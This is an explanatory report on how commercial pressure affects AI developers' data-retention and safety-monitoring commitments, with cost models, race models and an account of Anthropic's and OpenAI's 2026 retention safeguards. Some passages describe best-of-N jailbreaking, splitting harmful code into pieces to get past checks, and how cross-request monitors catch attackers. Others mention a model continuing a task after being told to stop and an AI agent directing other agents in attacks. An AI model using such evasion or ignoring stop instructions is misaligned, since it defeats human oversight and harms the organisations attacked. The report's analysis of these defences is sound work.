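# Commercial pressure on AI developers' privacy and safety commitments

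## The parties, the commitments and the data involved

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make commitments about how they handle people's data and keep their models safe. A commitment is any statement by a developer about what it will or will not do, whether in a contract, a published policy or a public pledge. Keeping a commitment can reduce sales or slow the developer down, so customers, partners and investors sometimes ask for a looser version. They also sometimes ask for a stricter one.

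Suppose a bank wants to give its 20,000 employees an AI model. It requires that the developer keep no logs of what staff type and that the bank's managers be able to read any employee's chats. Developers already sell something close to each of these, but the two are awkward to combine. Managers can read only chats that somebody has stored, so if the developer stores nothing, the bank has to store them itself. Anthropic, for instance, has a Compliance API, through which a customer's software can retrieve records of staff activity. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API does not capture sessions on employees' machines if the customer has arranged for Anthropic to keep no data.

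### Who wants what

The bank is a business customer, an organisation that pays for a model and gives it to its staff or builds it into a product. Its employees are the users, who write the prompts but neither pay for the model nor set the rules. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the administrators of a business account may access the content of people who join it. An employee who asks the model about an illness or a quarrel with a supervisor may be glad that the developer keeps nothing, but would still not want the supervisor to be able to read the conversation. The bank's clients also have a stake, because staff will paste their documents into prompts without anyone consulting them.

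The developer wants the bank's fees. It also wants to know if someone with a stolen password is using the bank's account to plan a break-in elsewhere, which is hard to detect without looking at the account's traffic.

Many business customers reach a model through a cloud partner such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Which company handles their data can depend on both the cloud service and the model, and it takes some reading to find out. When a customer uses Claude, Anthropic's model, on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor (the legal term for a company that handles data on another's behalf). When the customer uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. But for the OpenAI models that Microsoft itself hosts in Foundry, Microsoft promises that prompts do not reach OpenAI.

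Investors want growth, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that against a stated public purpose. A government buyer, like a bank that buys the developer's services, is a paying customer with secrets. But it may also want to use the system for purposes the developer forbids, such as mass surveillance, and it is part of the state that regulates the developer.

### What happens to a prompt

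When an employee submits a question, the text goes to a data centre, where the model computes a response. Nothing stays inside the model afterwards, but working copies can remain elsewhere. OpenAI may keep a prompt in an encrypted, partly processed form for up to 24 hours on the machine that handled it. It also lets approved customers choose the region where their data are kept, and charges 10% more for this on newer models.

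While this goes on, classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) check the prompt and the response. Microsoft filters harmful content at this point. These checks don't need stored text, so a promise to keep nothing does not stop them. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even for customers whose text it does not keep.

The prompt and response then normally go into a log. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. It uses them for safety monitoring, meaning automated or human checks for misuse by people or harmful actions by the model. Other data is stored only because a feature needs it. For example, a file that a customer uploads through the API stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set.

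People read some of the stored text. Microsoft's reviewers, who look for abuse, can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a team manager's approval. Google's reviewers read a subset of consumer chats to improve its products. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps those reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Customer-managed keys are a stricter safeguard, because the business customer holds the encryption keys and the developer's staff cannot read the stored text.

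Anthropic commits in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* to delete API prompts and responses within 30 days. But it may keep text for two years if its classifiers flag it as a violation, and it may keep the classifiers' scores for seven years.

Retention means keeping prompts and responses after the model has answered, and training use means using people's conversations to train later models. A developer can keep a prompt for a month and never train on it. If it does train on the prompt, deleting the stored copy does not undo the training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains to consumers that switching training off does not remove their data from training runs already under way or from finished models.

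Consumers and business customers usually get different terms at each of these steps, and the terms differ most on training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the usual pattern, in which the developer may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out but does not train on business data unless the customer opts in.

| Step | Commitment that governs it | Usual consumer terms | Usual business terms |
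|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Seldom any; developers reserve the right to run them | On | On, even where the developer keeps no text |
| Retention | A time limit, or a promise to keep nothing | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days more (Anthropic, OpenAI); 18 months unless the user changes the setting (Google) | Up to 30 days for API traffic (Anthropic, OpenAI), with exceptions |
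| Human review | Rules on who may read the text, and when | For safety and, at Google, also to improve products | Flagged or suspicious material (Microsoft) |
| Training use | Opt-in or opt-out | Allowed unless the user switches it off (OpenAI) | Off unless the customer opts in (OpenAI, Anthropic) |

In 2025, Anthropic moved towards the common practice for consumer products. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, because users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, and the new policy allowed training unless they switched it off.

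The bank wants zero data retention (ZDR) from the developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines ZDR as a promise not to retain prompts or responses once the company has processed a request. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recommends asking any provider where it stores data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. ZDR mainly answers the second question.

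ZDR also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years whatever the arrangement. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Features that have to store data, such as batch processing, fall outside ZDR at both companies, as do some whole products. Anthropic's standard ZDR arrangement covers software that the bank builds on the API, but not the chat windows of Claude Enterprise, where most of the 20,000 employees would probably be typing. A bank that asks for "no logs" therefore needs to specify the product, features and model.

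### What makes a commitment binding

The bank's strongest protection is its contract. If the developer keeps logs that it agreed not to keep, the bank can sue or take its business elsewhere. But the contract protects the bank only as far as its wording goes, and developers include exceptions. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, after written notice. The bank's employees are not parties to the contract. OpenAI's European privacy policy does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, which is governed by its agreements with them. An employee who wants to delete a work account has to ask the employer.

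Under privacy law, people in Europe can ask OpenAI for access to their personal data or for its deletion, and can complain to a data protection authority. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In January 2024, according to Hunton's *FTC Reminds AI Companies to Uphold Privacy Commitments*, the agency told AI companies that they must keep their privacy promises wherever they make them, including in promotional material. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024) reports that a month later the agency warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for companies to loosen their data practices and tell consumers only through a retroactive change of terms. Both statements were blog posts, which show how the agency read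 the law at the time but carry much less weight than a court ruling.

Safety commitments are mostly in a different document, the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A 2025 California law, SB 53, gave these frameworks legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, so neither the bank nor its employees can sue for that penalty. Internal whistleblowers at the developer can sue if the company retaliates against them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Because the developer writes the framework, a cautious company that promises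 a lot risks more penalties than one that promises little.

Public pledges are the easiest commitments to make, and a customer would struggle to sue over a sentence in an announcement. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic said it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This pledge is firmer than most because Anthropic repeats the promise about retained data in its product documentation, and the FTC has said that promises in promotional material count as commitments. A safety pledge that appears in no contract or framework is backed by little except the company's reputation.

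Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Such rules could determine, for example, how a model should answer an employee who asks whether the boss can read the chat. Developers enforce the rules through training, which works imperfectly. Outsiders can do little more than test the models and publish what they find.

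### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure on all these commitments has three main sources:

- Customer requests: a buyer like the bank makes its purchase depend on different terms.
- Growth targets: a developer judges its teams against internal goals for users, usage time or revenue, and looser rules on data or releases can help them get there.
- Partnership terms: a cloud company, a government or an investor offers distribution, a large contract or capital, and attaches conditions.

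Growth targets put the most pressure on consumer data. Developers can use chats to improve their models, and Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes a "powerful business incentive" to change existing privacy policies. OpenAI may also use past chats to personalise the advertisements on its cheaper plans, which can help it sell advertising, though in Europe it needs the user's consent. Customer requests often create pressure for more privacy. The bank, for example, is asking for more than the standard terms provide.

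However, more privacy can mean less safety monitoring, because a check limited to one request at a time cannot detect a pattern across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them might pass for a clumsy question, so detecting the attack requires a record of the earlier prompts. OpenAI adds a case that need not involve anyone with harmful intent, in which a model working on a long task continues after someone has told it to stop.

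Anthropic and OpenAI describe the problem in much the same way, which is some evidence for their account because they compete for the same customers. But each was also introducing a product that it presented as the remedy, and neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse the single-request checks miss. The conflict became public in 2026, when Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and many business customers found they could not accept the requirement.

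Companies can also weaken a privacy setting for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* allows the company to train on what people type in sessions of Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even if they have switched training off. The stated purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. When Anthropic asked consumers for their chats in 2025, it said the data would make later models more capable and improve its systems for detecting harmful content. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much each influenced the decision.

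## Estimating how much pressure a commitment is under

Before a developer decides whether to loosen a commitment, it can estimate how strong its incentive to do so is. The estimate compares two amounts:

- Profit at risk if it keeps the commitment = contract value × profit margin × chance that the customer leaves over it
- Cost of loosening the commitment = chance of discovery × (lost trust + fines + staff departures) + harm to users and other people

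The harm is outside the brackets because people suffer it whether or not anyone discovers the cause. It is also the only item the company mostly does not pay for, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will leave it out.

Suppose the developer has promised to check all traffic to its strongest model for patterns of misuse across requests. The bank asks for a quiet exemption to protect its clients' secrets. Every figure in this table is invented.

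| Item | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value per year × margin × chance the bank leaves | $20 million × 50% × 30% | $3.0 million profit at risk |
| Chance of discovery × (lost trust + fines + departures) | 10% × ($12 million + $1 million + $2 million) | $1.5 million cost to the company |
| Chance of an attack that the checks would have stopped × damage to outsiders | 2% × $200 million | $4.0 million harm to others |

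If the developer counts only its own money, it should grant the exemption, because the expected cost of $1.5 million is less than the $3 million of profit it would protect. If it also counts the harm to outsiders, the expected cost rises to $5.5 million and it should refuse.

The answer depends heavily on guessed probabilities. Counting only its own money, the developer would still refuse if the chance of losing the bank were below 15%, or if the chance of discovery were above 20%. Counting the harm as well, it would refuse unless the chance of losing the bank were above 55%. A sales team and a safety team could each get the answer they want by changing one estimate, so it helps to write the estimates down before the negotiation starts.

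A refusal prevents less harm if the bank might go to a rival that runs no such checks, because the harm would then happen anyway. If there is a 30% chance of that, a refusal still prevents 70% of the expected harm, or $2.8 million. The full cost of loosening is then $4.3 million, which is still more than the profit at risk.

### The chance that a customer leaves

Customers can easily threaten to leave an AI developer, but switching can take a lot of work once they have built software around its model. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Among that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and only 13% needed almost none, so about 6% of all respondents reported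 an easy swap. Of those who swapped, 45% found that the new model did worse and either reworked the application or went back to the old model.

Engineers fit their prompts, tools and tests to one model, and a replacement can behave differently. PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning (further training of a model on a company's own examples) partly because it had to repeat the work with each new model. The survey question covered any replacement, including a newer model from the same developer, so the results are better evidence of how hard switching is than of how often customers leave. In a separate IBM survey, about 70% of executives said it would be hard to switch their main AI vendor or model, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026).

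However, a customer can take away a lot of revenue without switching anything off. The bank might leave its existing software on Claude and give its next project to a rival. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic's contracts make this easy. About 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut their usage or terminate with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would weaken such threats.

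Customers can also move to several credible rivals. Among 162 companies that named their main platform for building AI agents in an August 2026 survey, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Yet Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. The two results are compatible because a company can pay several developers and build mainly on one. A company that already pays two developers can more easily move work from one to the other.

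The estimate should use the chance that the customer leaves because of the commitment. A customer unhappy about price may mention privacy too, but looser privacy terms will not keep it. In November 2026, Anthropic released a new model priced 20% below the one it replaced, and Axios quotes an executive who calls the risk of companies moving to cheaper models "existential". The causes are hard to separate even when a company's accounts are public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the 30-day retention rule as one reason for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, alongside unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, but he does not put a figure on any of them.

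For consumer products, the estimate has to cover many small subscriptions. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments that found that paying consumers often switch or cancel. But in April 2026, only 2.9% of the consumers in the study's baseline data paid for any of the four services it covered. People on free plans have no payment to withdraw, although they can stop using the product.

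### What a lost customer costs

The worked example used a margin of 50%, but a developer could defend almost any figure, depending on which costs it counts. Anthropic is the best example, because it filed a prospectus in October 2026, while OpenAI's share sale was still to come. According to Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, a margin of about 85%. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and including that lowers the margin to about 26%.

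The higher figure, 85%, is more accurate for a decision about one customer, because losing the bank would not reduce research costs. Using it raises the profit at risk in the example from $3 million to $5.1 million.

Long-term contracts for computing power can add to the pressure. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to cloud providers at $475 billion or more, and Anthropic owes much of that even if its customers use little. Other totals are larger, partly because they include leased chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range starting at $542 billion, and *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives a total of about $800 billion. Even the lowest figure is about seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. By comparison, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June.

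If the developer has to pay for the computing power whether or not the bank uses it, losing the bank saves it almost nothing. The margin is then close to 100% and the profit at risk is $6 million, which is more than the $5.5 million cost of loosening, including the harm to outsiders. The size of the developer's payment obligations can thus reverse the decision even if it counts that harm. This holds only if the capacity would stand idle without the bank. When computing power is scarce, another customer will buy what the bank gave up, so losing the bank costs the developer very little.

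In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth to slow. Still, Parekh notes that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its spending on computing had fallen from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. Anthropic could withstand losing a good many banks as customers in any one year, but a long stretch of slow growth would be harder to withstand.

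Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the main suppliers of this computing power, have also invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could put their own computing needs first. A dispute with one of them could therefore cost Anthropic more than the value of that company's purchases, and the simple comparison would leave out this extra loss.

### Harm that falls on other people

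A developer is less able to estimate the $200 million of damage than any other figure in the example, and has the least reason to try. If victims sue and win, some of the harm becomes the company's own cost and should move to that line of the table. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims bear whatever loss the company and its insurers cannot pay, even if they win in court.

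Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to shareholders at length but risks to everyone else only briefly. He argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. His description is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors. If it leaves out a risk to the public, that is weak evidence that the company ignores the risk.

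Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This legal duty requires them to give some weight to harm to outsiders, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up for each dollar of harm avoided.

### Rewards inside the company

So far we have treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but the people who handle the bank's request have their own targets. If the bank leaves, the loss appears in a sales manager's figures that quarter, but nobody's figures improve when monitoring prevents a break-in at another company.

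*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. An employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the second task, perhaps with some error, but not the first. It pays a wage of *αx* + *β*, where *x* is the measured output, *α* is the bonus rate and *β* is a fixed amount.

The model makes three assumptions. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The worker will do some work for a fixed wage alone. And the unmeasured task is vital, so the employer gets nothing of value if the worker neglects it completely.

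Under these assumptions, the best bonus rate is zero. With a positive bonus, the worker earns more for the same effort by moving hours to the measured task, so the worker spends all their time on it and the value of the job falls to zero. With a negative bonus, the worker drops the measured task and also works less. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the time as the employer asks.

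Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. For an AI developer, the measured task might be increasing the number of weekly users, and the unmeasured one might be explaining a privacy setting clearly or looking for a rare but dangerous failure. A team with a large bonus tied to weekly users will have less time for the unmeasured work, even if every member sincerely supports the company's commitments.

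Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that leaves some bonuses in place. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, and pay bonuses only in the first. A developer could do this by giving safety decisions to staff whose pay does not depend on growth.

The zero-bonus result is an extreme case. The same theory favours a larger bonus if work on one task makes the other easier. For example, engineers who tidy up a system to make it faster may well make it easier to monitor. The model also leaves out workers who care about the unmeasured task for its own sake. They will resist the incentive of a bonus for a while, but they are also the most likely to resign over a broken commitment, so the cost comparison includes departures.

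### Races between companies

Competition can weaken safety even if each company solves its internal problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

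The winner's AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

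In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those races is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams therefore lowers safety, because a team that rarely wins has less to lose by taking risks.

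Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
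| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except in the middle row, where five teams are safer than two once capability matters enough. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. AI developers in 2026 are nearest to this case, because they publish test results for their models and outsiders rank them. Secrecy would not necessarily help, since Armstrong and colleagues point out that it makes trust and agreements between teams harder. Reducing enmity is a safer aim. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and full information, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

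These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one prize, but AI developers sell to overlapping customers, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next model. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. The discussion also raised the possibility that an AI needs some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. The cost comparison also leaves out the losses of people outside the race, because in the model a team loses no more in a disaster than the prize it hoped to win.

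### When trust sells

The race model leaves out customers, who may pay for what the teams cut. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that data privacy has become a key consideration for companies choosing an AI vendor, partly because some executives fear that their know-how will leak to competitors. When Anthropic's retention rule angered customers, OpenAI advertised that it still offered zero data retention. Some companies have looked at open models, which they can download and run on their own systems, although these take more expertise and may be less capable. A developer that loosens a privacy commitment therefore risks losing customers to these alternatives.

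The argument is weaker for safety monitoring. The bank will pay for its own privacy because it benefits directly. Checks for misuse do protect the bank if someone steals a password, but much of the benefit goes to non-customers whose systems the thief would have attacked.

Developers also earn more from keeping a promise if customers can check that they are keeping it. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they do not train on business customers' data, yet that has not ended the worries Forlini describes. A firm stand can even put off customers who have no objection to it. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

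Developers may still be able to agree among themselves on safety when customers will not pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when this is likely to work. It helps if companies trust each other to cooperate, all gain a lot from careful development and all lose a lot from careless development. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one (low exposure) and gains little by being the only one to cheat (low advantage).

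The retention dispute in the first half of 2026 looks like a case of high exposure, because Anthropic tightened its monitoring alone and a competitor used the change to court its customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. The losses from a catastrophe would be widely shared, however, and Askell and colleagues think that some companies focus too much on their position relative to rivals and overestimate how far their interests conflict. Correcting that belief would make cooperation easier, but the company that goes first would still be exposed unless there were a common rule or customers asked every developer for the same terms.

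The cost comparison is also incomplete because it covers only one request at a time. Suppose the developer has already given nine banks the quiet exemption, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery. A tenth exemption raises the chance that at least one is discovered by only about 4 percentage points. If the first discovery causes all the loss of trust, the tenth exemption has an expected cost to the developer of about $0.6 million, compared with $1.5 million for the first. The expected harm to outsiders is still $4 million for each exemption.

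## Answering enterprise demands for zero data retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days from customers using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Customers that wanted Anthropic to keep no data could no longer get its newest models on those terms. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. OpenAI had already previewed a similar one.

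Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are both Covered Models and share the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

### The 30-day rule

Most customers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their text. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Those agreements still applied to older models, but an organisation that wanted the new ones had to switch retention on. According to Anthropic, it could do this for just one workspace, although customers on Microsoft's cloud needed a separate subscription. At the bank, employees using Claude Enterprise's chat interface would have noticed no change, since standard ZDR never covered it. The engineers building software on the API would have had to choose between the best model and the bank's no-logs policy.

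*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes the rule as a forced exception to customers' existing contracts. That is a fair description from the view of a customer who expected ZDR to cover Anthropic's future releases, but the agreements had never been absolute. An Anthropic help page from 2024 already allowed the company to store a ZDR customer's text where needed to "combat misuse". The June rule went much further because it covered all traffic to the new models, including traffic from customers nobody suspected of misuse.

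By default, no Anthropic employee could read the text. If automated systems flagged any of it, a small group of approved reviewers could open the flagged text, and Anthropic recorded every access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Eligible customers could add encryption keys that they managed themselves. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything except safety.

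Anthropic said it would delete the text after 30 days "in almost all cases". In a Hacker News thread started by lebovic, one reader objected that the word "almost" would let Anthropic keep data for as long as it wanted. The written exceptions are narrower than that, covering only flagged text and legal requirements. But Anthropic decides what its systems flag, and it may keep flagged text for two years.

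### How customers reacted

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Microsoft sells Claude to its own cloud customers, but its lawyers would not put the company's proprietary data through the new model on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

Regulated companies had the most trouble. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is too strong as a general claim, because the GDPR covers personal data and allows a supplier to store it on a customer's behalf under a suitable contract.

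Anthropic says it heard about more practical obstacles. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and audit the new storage. Some companies also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer would not be approved to read it, however carefully Anthropic logged access.

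Some customers agreed with the reasoning behind the rule even if they could not accept its terms. Anthropic says the businesses it consulted generally understood why stored data helps security, although it had an interest in saying so. When it announced the replacement, it quoted Stripe, a payments company, which welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own cloud account.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites a mid-August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule, and that Anthropic could lose business if its rivals imposed nothing similar. Five days after that report, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR.

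### Why detection needs a memory

Anthropic made the rule mainly because some attacks are visible only when many requests are examined together. A small calculation shows how strong this argument is.

Suppose that one customer in 100,000 is an attacker. The developer sees a request of a kind that attackers send twice as often as other customers do, such as a question about how a particular login system handles errors. Each such request doubles the odds that the sender is an attacker:

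odds after *n* requests = (1 / 99,999) × 2ⁿ

| Suspicious requests seen together | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the customer is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 to 98 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 to 1 |

If the developer blocked everyone who sent one such request, nearly all of the people blocked would be innocent. A customer who has sent twenty is probably an attacker, although about 9% of customers with that record would still be innocent. A check that retains nothing between requests can only use the evidence from a single request.

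The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The developer knows roughly how rare attackers are.
- Each request carries the same weight, and the ratio of two is correct.
- All twenty requests demonstrably come from the same customer.
- The requests are independent, so that each one is new evidence.

The last assumption fails easily. An engineer at the bank who is testing its login page might send twenty similar questions in an afternoon. If those amount to only four independent pieces of evidence, the odds are about 1 to 6,250, and the engineer should be left alone.

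Twenty suspicious requests in a row is also an unusually clear pattern. Suppose instead that 20% of an attacker's requests look suspicious, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Each suspicious request still doubles the odds, but each ordinary one lowers them by about 11%. The developer would need about 310 requests from an attacker, on average, to reach odds of 10 to 1. A real attack may therefore take days to stand out, which is a reason to keep records for weeks rather than an hour.

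However, none of this requires the developer to keep any text. It could score each request, add the score to a running total for the account and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information over time. His point leaves open what information it must retain.

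The argument for keeping the text is that scores lose information. Best-of-N jailbreaking is recognizable because hundreds of prompts are variations on one another, which a list of scores may not show. An attacker can also split a harmful program into harmless-looking pieces, which a checker has to reassemble. If a classifier flags the bank's engineer by mistake, somebody has to read the text to find out. These are good reasons, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement how many attacks a running total would miss.

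Anthropic does have some evidence that comparing requests works in practice. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger points to a passage about attackers who take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests. The blogger considers this the more grounded part of the argument and compares it to ordinary security logging.

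Anthropic's September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) adds a larger case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises it as an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The report's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which is a Covered Model. They show that attackers do spread attacks over many requests. They are weaker evidence that Fable 5 in particular needed a new rule, though it was not yet on sale for most of that period.

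### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) set it directly against Anthropic's rule. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends a request. The existing automated checks examine it on its own, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
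3. Automated systems read related requests together and look for patterns.
4. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The customer can look into the alert in its own records and can choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal.

Anthropic's plan leaked to Bloomberg a day after OpenAI's preview. On 1 September, Anthropic confirmed it under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). As in OpenAI's plan, the text sits in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Automated systems scan it for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. The main difference is that Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

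Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Consultation on that scale must have started well before OpenAI's preview, so Anthropic did not simply copy OpenAI in two weeks, though the preview may have affected the timing.

EFS was not ready on 1 September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A public beta of EFS had opened by 23 November, when Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. According to Pogorelec, the beta responds to a suspected threat by creating a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or feed into the software it uses to track other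 security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the text in its own records.

Both developers promise that their employees cannot read the text, but their software must decrypt it to search for attacks. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs Anthropic's safeguards and the data stay in its environment, so fewer companies are involved. Elsewhere, the customer has to trust that Anthropic's software does only what Anthropic says it does.

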